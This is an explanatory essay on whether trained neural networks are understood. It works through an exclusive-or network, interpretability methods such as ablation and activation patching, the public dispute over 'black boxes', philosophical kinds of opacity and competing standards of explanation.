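# Is deep learning understood? The dispute over black boxes and what counts as explaining a trained neural network

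## What can be seen inside a trained neural network?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. People choose the form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. These networks now recognise images, help to diagnose diseases, and write text and software. People who build them often say that nobody understands how they work. Others reply that anyone can read every number in a network, and that researchers have explained many of its workings. Both sides agree on how a network computes and how training produces it.

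### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After training, the activations still depend on the network's input, but the weights (also called parameters, and usually taken to include the biases) stay the same for every input.

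Neurons come in layers. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook section, defines a network as a chain of functions, f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))). Each function is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns another list, and the number of functions is the network's depth. The last layer gives the output. The layers before it are "hidden", meaning that nobody specifies in advance what their neurons should compute. The nonlinear step makes depth worthwhile, because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

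### A network worked by hand

Exclusive-or is the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) use the example in their lecture slides and take it from *Deep Learning*, the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of the network fits in a table.

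| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on. These three sentences fully explain the network.

The hidden layer is essential here. Suppose a network without one outputs 1 whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. To output 0 on (0, 0), b must be zero or less. To output 1 when only one input is on, w1 + b and w2 + b must both be above zero, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, is too. Since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b is at least as large as that sum, and the network wrongly outputs 1 on (1, 1). *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course, says this limitation helped bring on the first "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest from roughly 1969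 to 1986.

Hidden neurons get around the obstacle by converting the input into a new representation. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become the hidden activations (1, 0), while (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), and a weighted sum of these activations is enough. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, treats the idea that the right representation makes a hard problem easy as the principle underlying all of deep learning.

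The explanation applies to this network, not to every network that computes exclusive-or. The network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) gives the same four answers without counting. One of its hidden neurons responds when only the first input is on, and the other responds when only the second is on. Someone who saw only the table of inputs and outputs could not tell which network produced it.

### How training sets the weights

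A person can write down weights that compute exclusive-or, but nobody knows how to write down weights that continue an arbitrary English sentence. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville textbook, the advantage of deep learning is that the designer only has to find the right general family of functions, and learning finds the particular function within it.

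Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The new value of a weight w is w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size.

The exclusive-or network is small enough to show one step of training by hand. Suppose the weight in front of h2 is −1 when it should be −2. On the input (1, 1) the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. If the loss is the squared error, it is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the faulty weight is 2 × (output − target) × h2, which is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.64. If the other weights stay fixed, further steps bring the faulty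 weight closer to −2. The other three inputs don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero on each of them. In real training all the weights move at once, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the layers.

A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually came next. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes trillions of repetitions of this task, with a slight change to the parameters after each attempt. Each change is calculated with elementary calculus. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the model's outputs, so a tidy arrangement of weights and a tangled one have the same loss if their outputs agree. Training therefore doesn't require weights that a person could read.

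### From nine weights to trillions

The language models at the centre of the dispute are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back into it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream". Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer holds several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. An MLP layer holds ordinary neurons, which work on each token's vector separately. The final vector is therefore the token's original vector plus everything the heads and neurons have added, and a last set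 of weights turns it into a score for every token that could come next.

These operations are no more mysterious than those in the exclusive-or network, but there are far more of them. The exclusive-or network has nine weights, counting its biases, including the output's bias of zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the company put all of them on the public repository Hugging Face in November 2026. About 104 billion are active at a time, because the model is a "mixture of experts", in which only a few of many parallel blocks of neurons run on each token. *Kimi K3*, the model card of its predecessor, lists 93 layers and 896 such experts, of which 16 are selected for each token. (The running sum simplifies this design somewhat, because layers in Kimi K3 can also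 draw on the vectors of earlier layers through an attention score, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out.) Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, reports that Amazon also has a downloadable model at this scale, with 55 billion weights active per token.

Anyone with enough storage can open such a file and read any weight exactly, and with enough hardware they can also run the model on a prompt and record every activation. Reading every weight in Kimi K3.1 Pro at one per second would take about 89,000 years.

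Length is not the only problem, though. The explanation of the exclusive-or network came from noticing that x1 + x2 is a count, not from reading nine numbers one after another. No comparable explanation is at hand for a weight picked at random from Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Quanta Magazine, the parameters and activations of language models in general give researchers data that any neuroscientist would envy, but not an explanation, and someone who has them would still struggle to predict the response to a new prompt. The numbers do determine the response, or at least the probabilities from which a program draws it, but doing all the arithmetic is just running the model, and there is still no shorter way to predict the result.

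### Two senses of "black box"

People call neural networks black boxes for two quite different reasons, and arguments go astray when one stands in for the other.

The first is secrecy. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can only send in text and receive text back. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a study that ran one closed and one open model side by side, notes that researchers can keep a fixed copy of open weights and rerun it indefinitely, whereas a hosted commercial model can change while they are using it. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a ranking of models by test scores as of 1 September 2026 has closed models in the first four places and open ones in the next four. "Open" usually means only that the weights can be downloaded. Mozilla examined sixteen notable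 open releases, and none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

The second reason is complexity. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes black-box models as so complex that even their designers do not fully understand them. Philosophers have further divided this sense of "black box" into several kinds of opacity.

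Either condition can hold without the other. If a company put the exclusive-or network behind a paid service and hid the weights, it would be a black box only because of secrecy, and publishing the weights would fix that. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released the weights, the data and the training code. Nothing about that model is secret, but its weights come with no explanation. People who have full access to a model can also fail to understand it. Elhage and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which trains its own large models, so lack of access was hardly the reason they wrote in 2021 that they remained "a very long way from being able to fully reverse engineer such models". When builders of networks say that nobody understands them, they mean that the networks are complex, so replying that the weights are public does not address their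 point.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The exclusive-or network can illustrate the field's basic terms.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. "Both inputs are on" is a feature of the exclusive-or network, and h2 represents it. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word often means an input variable, such as a pixel or a column in a table, and MIT News uses it that way.)

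A *direction* is a sum of a layer's activations, each multiplied by a fixed number. The combination h1 − 2·h2, for example, stands for "exactly one input is on", which neither hidden neuron does alone. The word comes from geometry, because the activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the multipliers define a line along which to measure the point's position. Interpretability researchers often look for features in directions rather than single neurons, partly because many of them suspect that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

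A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The whole exclusive-or network is one circuit. In small transformers with only attention layers, Elhage and colleagues traced circuits through individual heads. Some of a head's weights determine how strongly the current token draws on each earlier token, and the rest determine how those earlier tokens change the scores for the next token.

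A proposed circuit is a claim about causes, which recording activations cannot establish. Researchers therefore also change the activations while the network runs. In *ablation*, they remove or overwrite a component to see how the output changes. Setting h2 to zero changes the four outputs from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last output changes, so h2 matters only when both inputs are on.

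*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. In the run on (0, 0), h1 is 0. If we copy that value into the run on (1, 0), the output drops from 1 to 0, the same output as for (0, 0). Copying h2 instead changes nothing, because h2 is 0 in both runs. So h1 alone accounts for the difference in output between these two inputs. A patch can also mislead. If we copy h2 = 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0), the output is −1, a value that the intact network doesn't give for any of its four inputs.

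Both methods have further complications in language models. After an ablation, other components sometimes compensate for the missing part, an effect Quanta Magazine calls "emergent self-repair". This can make a component look unnecessary even though the intact model uses it. Researchers have used patching to find where a model stores certain facts. But even with strong evidence that a concept is stored in one part of a model, they can sometimes change how the model uses that concept by editing a different part.

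## What do people mean when they say nobody understands neural networks?

People who say nobody understands neural networks seldom specify which part of a network's working they mean. Matt Welsh (2023), in *The End of Programming*, an essay for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), predicted that trained AI systems would replace most hand-written programs, and wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". In slides for an ACM talk the same year, he called this a "dirty secret" and gave the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers found this ability by experiment, and nobody had designed it into the models. So Welsh partly meant that builders do not know in advance what their models will be able to do.

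Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, put the complaint more mildly in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), writing that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than "our understanding of their underlying principles". On the podcast Masters of Scale, he compared them with the Bayesian networks of his graduate years. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable that somebody has named, and each arc for a probabilistic link between two variables. In those days, he recalled, "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing".

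In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds such models, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody can tell at a precise level why it chose certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake although it is usually right. He contrasted this with a video game character, which speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Generative AI, in a phrase he took from his co-founder Chris Olah, is "grown" more than built: developers set the conditions, and the internal mechanisms emerge from there. In a footnote he narrowed the claim, noting that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, such as snowflakes, economies and the development of the brain.

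Leo Gao of OpenAI, who did early work on interpretability, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against the development of superhuman AI, and his co-author quote him in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* They say that executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have admitted the same.

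### "We know exactly how deep learning works"

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, contradicted Welsh on the website of Communications of the ACM, the magazine that had published his essay. "We know exactly how deep learning works," Hill wrote, calling it a "number-crunching white box".

Hill argues that deep learning looks mysterious only because people try to force its results into familiar concepts, and that the search for meaningful neurons is misguided. Hill's example is a network that recognises dogs, though its neurons do not seem to stand for a wet nose, ears or fur. People find this puzzling, but Hill asks why neurons should represent those features. Someone who recognises a dog may be going by its gait or the tilt of its head without being able to say so, and a machine may rely on something people have no word for. Western societies once explained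 personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, but it would be astonishing to find neurons for those four in a network.

Hill and Welsh disagree less than their wording suggests. Hill claims to know the procedure, meaning the arithmetic and the rule that adjusts the weights. Welsh was talking about what the procedure produces, and Hill concedes that people cannot put that into their own concepts. Hill's main addition is to doubt that anyone should want to. That doubt rests partly on the factual assumption that networks mostly do not use features a person would recognise, which researchers can check by examining trained networks.

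The general reply "we know the maths" also gives the wrong level of detail. Yudkowsky and his co-author illustrate this with a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Somebody who asks how a differential works does not want to hear about quantum fields, even though physics fully determines how the gears move. Similarly, somebody who did the exclusive-or network's arithmetic without noticing the count would still not understand how the network works.

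W. B. Langdon raised a different objection in a letter to the magazine, arguing that this kind of ignorance is not new. He wrote that no person or team fully understands a large software system, since such systems can exceed a billion lines of code and their authors move on to other jobs, yet the world uses them every day. Welsh granted in his response that modern software is incredibly complex. But the comparison is limited, because somebody wrote each line of a conventional program for a reason, whereas nobody ever knew what a trained weight was for. The understanding of the program once existed, even if it was scattered among many people and later lost. Yudkowsky and his co-author contrast today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They say its engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence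 what changing a number would do.

### The claim that the problem had been solved

The strongest denial that AI models are still black boxes came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a November 2023 open letter to President Biden about AI policy. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often invoke the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements, but concluded that they ensured the integrity of open-source models. It later repeated this passage to the UK Parliament.

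In its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee, the firm also argued that open models free academics from the restrictions of proprietary platforms. That is a fair point about secrecy, but it is separate from the "black box" passage, which was about complexity.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false". *Lies and deception* (2024), Garrison Lovely's article on the firm's lobbying, quotes DeepMind's interpretability lead calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack said that he had not proofread the statement, which he called "clearly incorrect", and that he did not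 care much about the issue. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to a US Senate forum, also acknowledged under pressure that it was untrue. Yudkowsky and his co-author knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

Two people who had backed the claim of a finished solution thus no longer supported it. The claim's failure does not show that neural networks are completely opaque, and Nanda does not think they are. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he spoke of "mysterious black boxes" but also said that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". He compared his field to biology. Nothing in evolution or training favors results that people can read, yet biologists have learned a great deal about what evolution has produced.

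### Five questions about one mistake

A small error shows how many different things there are to understand. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots would say 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky describes how Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated the error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers had already recorded which texts most strongly activated each place inside the model and trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was bigger, the summaries linked some of the strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

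If this explanation is correct, we know why one output appeared. We still don't know what else the model has learned about numbers, which other questions it will get wrong, why gradient descent found weights that work at all, or why a model trained on finitely many sums can often do new ones. These are separate questions, and answering one may be of little use for another. For example, an engineer could know how often a model fails at arithmetic without knowing why, and a mathematician could prove that training will succeed on a certain kind of network but be unable to explain this particular output.

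The people in this dispute are mostly answering different questions. Horvitz's "underlying principles" sound like a theory of why training works and why its results carry over to new data. Hill's dog example is about what a network has learned. Amodei asks why a system produced a particular output and when it will fail. The Andreessen Horowitz passage, which refers to the logic behind a model's conclusions, is also about why a model produces particular outputs.

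### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers have names for several of these gaps. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl distinguish learning opacity from prediction opacity. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training. Prediction opacity concerns the finished network, and they describe it in two ways, as not knowing the reasons for the network's predictions and as not knowing which real-world patterns it encodes. The Transluce case shows that a person might find the reason for one prediction and still not know most of the patterns the network encodes.

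Florian Boge and Anders Søgaard had earlier made similar distinctions, which Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder summarise in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Søgaard separates training-opacity (not knowing why the parameters took these values given the data) from inference-opacity (not knowing why the network gives a certain output for a certain input). These categories match the five questions only roughly.

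| Question | Boge | Søgaard | Stein and Raidl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does training succeed? | how it learns | training-opacity, for the weights | learning opacity |
| Why does the result work on new data? | how it learns, in part | no term | learning opacity, in part |
| What was learned? | what it learns | no term | prediction opacity |
| Why did this output appear? | no term | inference-opacity | prediction opacity |
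| When will the system fail? | no term | no term | no term |

Learning opacity is the broadest of the terms about training. Søgaard asks whether an expert who inspects a network can say how its data led to its parameters. Stein and Raidl also include general phenomena of training, such as its speed and benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the noise in its training data and still does well on new data. They argue that full access to the training process does not remove this opacity, because training behaves like other complex systems. A small change in the starting weights can grow into a large difference, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and different data can change the course of the whole process. They suspect that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

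Kathleen Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: how an algorithm functions as a whole, how code implements it, and what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input used. With a downloadable model, users can inspect the code and the run. Knowing how the algorithm functions is harder because a neural network involves two algorithms. Programmers wrote gradient descent and can explain each step, but nobody wrote the procedure that the trained weights carry out. Hill's "we know exactly" is true of gradient descent, while Welsh's "nobody" is about the procedure in the weights.

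None of the three pairs of terms covers failure, and whether failure belongs with opacity at all is in dispute. Amodei thinks that people cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour without understanding a model's internal mechanisms. Doboszewski and Elder argue that users can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining how it works inside. Their example is black hole imaging, where astronomers reconstruct a picture from sparse, noisy radio data and machine learning could clear a growing backlog. They would trust it there only if other methods provide independent checks on the results. Astronomers can run a second imaging method on the same data, but the condition is harder to meet for a chatbot, because no second method supplies the right answer to every prompt a user might type. People also try to trick chatbots into breaking their own rules, and Amodei points out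 that such tricks can be found only by trial.

### "Nobody knows how this chatbot works"

The claim that nobody understands a commercial chatbot is false if it means that nobody knows which calculations produce a reply or what procedure set the weights, because engineers at the company wrote the programs for both. Outsiders may not know these things because of secrecy or technical illiteracy, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell counts as a further source of opacity, but the claim is about everyone. It is also false if it means that people know nothing about what such models represent. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, although he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Some of the labels given to these features may be wrong, but all of them would have to be wrong for people to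 know nothing.

Other readings are true. No one can state what each number in a large chatbot means, as Deep Blue's engineers reportedly could for their program. Nor can anyone explain how the training text produced any given weight, or list in advance every prompt on which the chatbot will fail. No single person knows everything about the product either, but as Langdon points out in the letter, that applies to any large piece of software.

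Two readings of the claim remain. One is that nobody knows why training produces models that can handle text outside their training data, and whether that is true depends on how much the existing theory explains. The other is that nobody can say why the chatbot gave a particular reply. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether this second reading is true. Yudkowsky applauded at the end of the Transluce demonstration because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought, but he also held that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything about the meaning of a single one. Someone who only wanted to know why the model answered 9.11 might reasonably feel that the demonstration had explained it.

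## What would count as understanding a network?

People who disagree about whether Transluce explained the 9.11 mistake may be applying different standards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called some models interpretable and others not without defining the term. He found several ideas behind the term, three of which concern how a model works.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Large models of any kind lack it. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, even though many people regard linear models and decision trees as interpretable by nature.

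*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton warns that even readable weights can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge on a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that deep learning had no such guarantee.

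*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely cited review, treats these properties as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The exclusive-or network is a counterexample in Lipton's sense of the terms, because a person can work through it in seconds, yet training may fail to produce it. Suppose both hidden neurons' weights and biases start out negative. The neurons then output 0 on every input, and small changes to their weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. It can only move the output's bias to 0.5, which makes the network output 0.5 on every input.

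The terms have also changed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that people can examine the mathematical process from input to output. Any model with downloadable weights meets that definition, even one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Lipton adds that humans have none of the three properties. We accept a colleague's reasons for a decision without knowing anything about their brain. Lipton classes such reasons as post-hoc explanations, which can be useful even if they don't describe how the decision came about.

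### The problem, the algorithm and the hardware

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing machine can be understood at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why solving it is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers how the machine physically carries out those steps.

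In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this scheme to neural networks. They write that we know essentially everything there is to know formally at the implementation level, where the network multiplies matrices on a chip. We usually don't know the algorithm. The two exclusive-or networks, for example, solve the same problem and could run on the same chip, but only one of them counts its inputs.

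Even the computational level is less clear than it looks for a language model. "Predict the next word" correctly describes what training rewards, but that description is the same for a recipe, a proof and a chess game, and it doesn't specify which problem the model solves to continue each one.

### Changing a network and building one

On a causal standard, an explanation must predict what will happen when somebody changes the network. Transluce met this standard for one answer when it corrected the 9.11 mistake by suppressing activations. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, the philosophers Crook and Kästner treat the ability to intervene on a phenomenon as one of three marks of understanding it. The other two are the ability to predict it roughly without exact calculation and the ability to answer a broad range of questions about it in detail. All three abilities come in degrees, so on their view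 the question of whether we understand a network rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

A constructive standard, which is harder to meet, is that understanding a thing means being able to make it. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested in 2002 that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. For neural networks, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe success as having a language in which a programmer could directly write a network that recognises images or plays Go, without training it.

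However, writing the network down is not enough to understand it. Crook and Kästner quote the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that even if people could write out a trained network's equations by hand, the equations would be far less intelligible than older models because they would have so many terms and be so nonlinear. Anyone can copy weights from a file, so the constructive standard is only interesting if the programmer can work out what the weights should be from an account of the algorithm.

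### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

All these standards are easier to judge on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor to see whether those methods would reveal what electrical engineers already know about it.

Their machine was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari video game console used a nearly identical version. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this wiring diagram could run old games and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

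Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each running without a player. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. This is the electronic equivalent of a brain lesion and closely resembles ablation in a neural network.

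Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 stopped just one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong* and others to *Space Invaders*.

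That conclusion is wrong, although the data were correct. Transistors carry out simple functions, and groups of them make up circuits such as adders. An adder isn't specific to any game, but a game that needs one while starting up will fail without it. The lesions showed which transistors a game depended on, and Jonas and Kording warn that such a finding is unlikely to apply to other games.

Their other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as a cell in the visual system responds to light. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they plotted were not directly related to that brightness, and suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. They also reduced the whole chip's activity to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock,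 and one matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. Those are real variables in the chip, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information.

The lesions are a problem for a loose version of the causal standard. A list of 186 transistors and the games that stop when each is disabled is a true account of those interventions, and it predicts what will happen if somebody repeats them, but it is little help with a fourth game. An account in terms of adders and registers does help, because it describes what each part does in any program. So a causal explanation has to predict the results of untried interventions, in conditions other than those it was based on.

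Jonas and Kording did not conclude that experiments could never explain the chip. They thought they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Researchers who study neural networks have the advantage of being able to choose every input. But a small team designed the 6502 out of named modules, whereas nobody can say beforehand which modules training has produced in a network, or whether it has produced any.

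### Perhaps there is no short description

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asked what understanding would consist of in the extreme case of an artificial network for which we know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire history of training. Lillicrap and Kording later answered that it may have to consist mainly of the learning rule and the other things people chose before training began.

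They argue that people have so far needed a compact description of a thing to understand it in a meaningful way. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules cannot lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. People have tried for centuries to distil the game into instructional books, but any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a good deal. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity, and a system that also does everything else a human can do should be even harder to describe compactly.

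They suggest the reason is that a network has to store facts about the world that can't be derived from any principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. At the time, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

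By contrast, a few screens of code specify the architecture, the loss and the learning rule. Students learn to understand that code, and engineers can adapt it to build systems for other tasks. Lillicrap and Kording therefore conclude that "for the moment" we best understand networks through their development and learning. They allow that someone may yet find a compact description of a trained network or prove that none exists.

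The number of possible Go games is weak evidence. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. With large heaps the number of possible games is astronomical, yet one short rule based on exclusive-or identifies every winning position. The long failure to summarise Go is better evidence, but it shows only what people have managed so far.

The balloon example also conflates stored information with the procedure for using it. A dictionary has no short summary, because its entries are mostly arbitrary, but a child can learn how to look up a word. In the same way, a network could store millions of arbitrary facts and retrieve them with a procedure that takes a page to explain. Lillicrap and Kording come close to saying this when they hope that we may understand how a brain turns incompressible data into computation.

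Training sometimes seems to compress what a network has learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly begins to do well on new ones. The network's internal complexity usually falls at that point, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that a network can handle new data only by exploiting regularities, and that wherever there are regularities a shorter description exists. This is a reason to expect some compression in any network that generalises, but the result may still be too long for a person to follow. A shorter description can also be less clear, and they note that a zip file is smaller than the original but usually harder to read.

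### Does the recipe explain a failure?

If understanding a network means knowing how it was made, that knowledge should help when the network goes wrong. Lipton recounts how a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others. These patients died less often in the hospital records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, and the prediction would no longer have held.

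The data explain this error, rather than the architecture, loss or learning rule, which would have been the same with better records. Once we know how the doctors behaved, we can see without examining the weights that any model that fitted the records well would have learned the same pattern. Lillicrap and Kording count the data among the things that make a network, but they say that nobody can take in such data as a whole. One fact about the data was enough in the pneumonia case, but for a chatbot, somebody would have to find the relevant fact among trillions of words.

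Other failures depend on what the network learned from its data. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes an image classifier that mistook snowy landscapes for wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Someone who had seen the photographs could have guessed that this might happen, but the network might instead have learned to recognize wolves by their ears and muzzles. To find out which features it used, one has to test it on a picture of a wolf on grass or examine its internal workings.

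The exclusive-or networks show the same thing with numbers. Both have two hidden neurons and get all four training inputs right, and gradient descent can arrive at either, depending on the starting weights. If a faulty sensor sends the input (0.5, 0.5), the counting network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so it outputs 1. The other network computes ReLU(0) + ReLU(0) and outputs 0. The same training recipe and data can therefore lead to opposite answers. We could work out which network we got from the exact starting weights, but only by running the training again.

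Knowing the recipe makes some general predictions possible. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, lists several regularities that researchers have established by experiment, including that networks retrained on new data tend to forget what they learned before. An engineer who knows this can often explain why a model lost an old skill after an update. The recipe is much less help in explaining why a model that normally compares decimals correctly got one comparison wrong.

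### What if the missing knowledge is outside the network?

The pneumonia model could have misled the hospital even if it had been fully transparent, because people needed to know how doctors had treated asthma. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) makes a more general argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main obstacle to scientists learning about the world with a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity.

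One of Sullivan's examples is a deep network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its rivals. Even a complete account of its weights would not tell a doctor whether the patterns it uses have anything to do with the causes of schizophrenia. Only medical research can establish that. Until then, as Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises Sullivan's view, such a model tells us how the phenomenon might possibly come about. (Jensen prefers to compare machine learning models with phenomenological models, which describe regularities without claiming to give the mechanism behind them.)

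How much evidence is enough depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that value judgments of this kind affect the problem of opacity even when the researchers' interests stay the same.

Link uncertainty is about understanding schizophrenia, though, while the builders who say that nobody understands neural networks are talking about the networks themselves. The two are connected because medical researchers can hardly test whether a model's patterns are related to a disease until someone knows, at least roughly, which patterns the model uses. They don't need to know every weight to do that.

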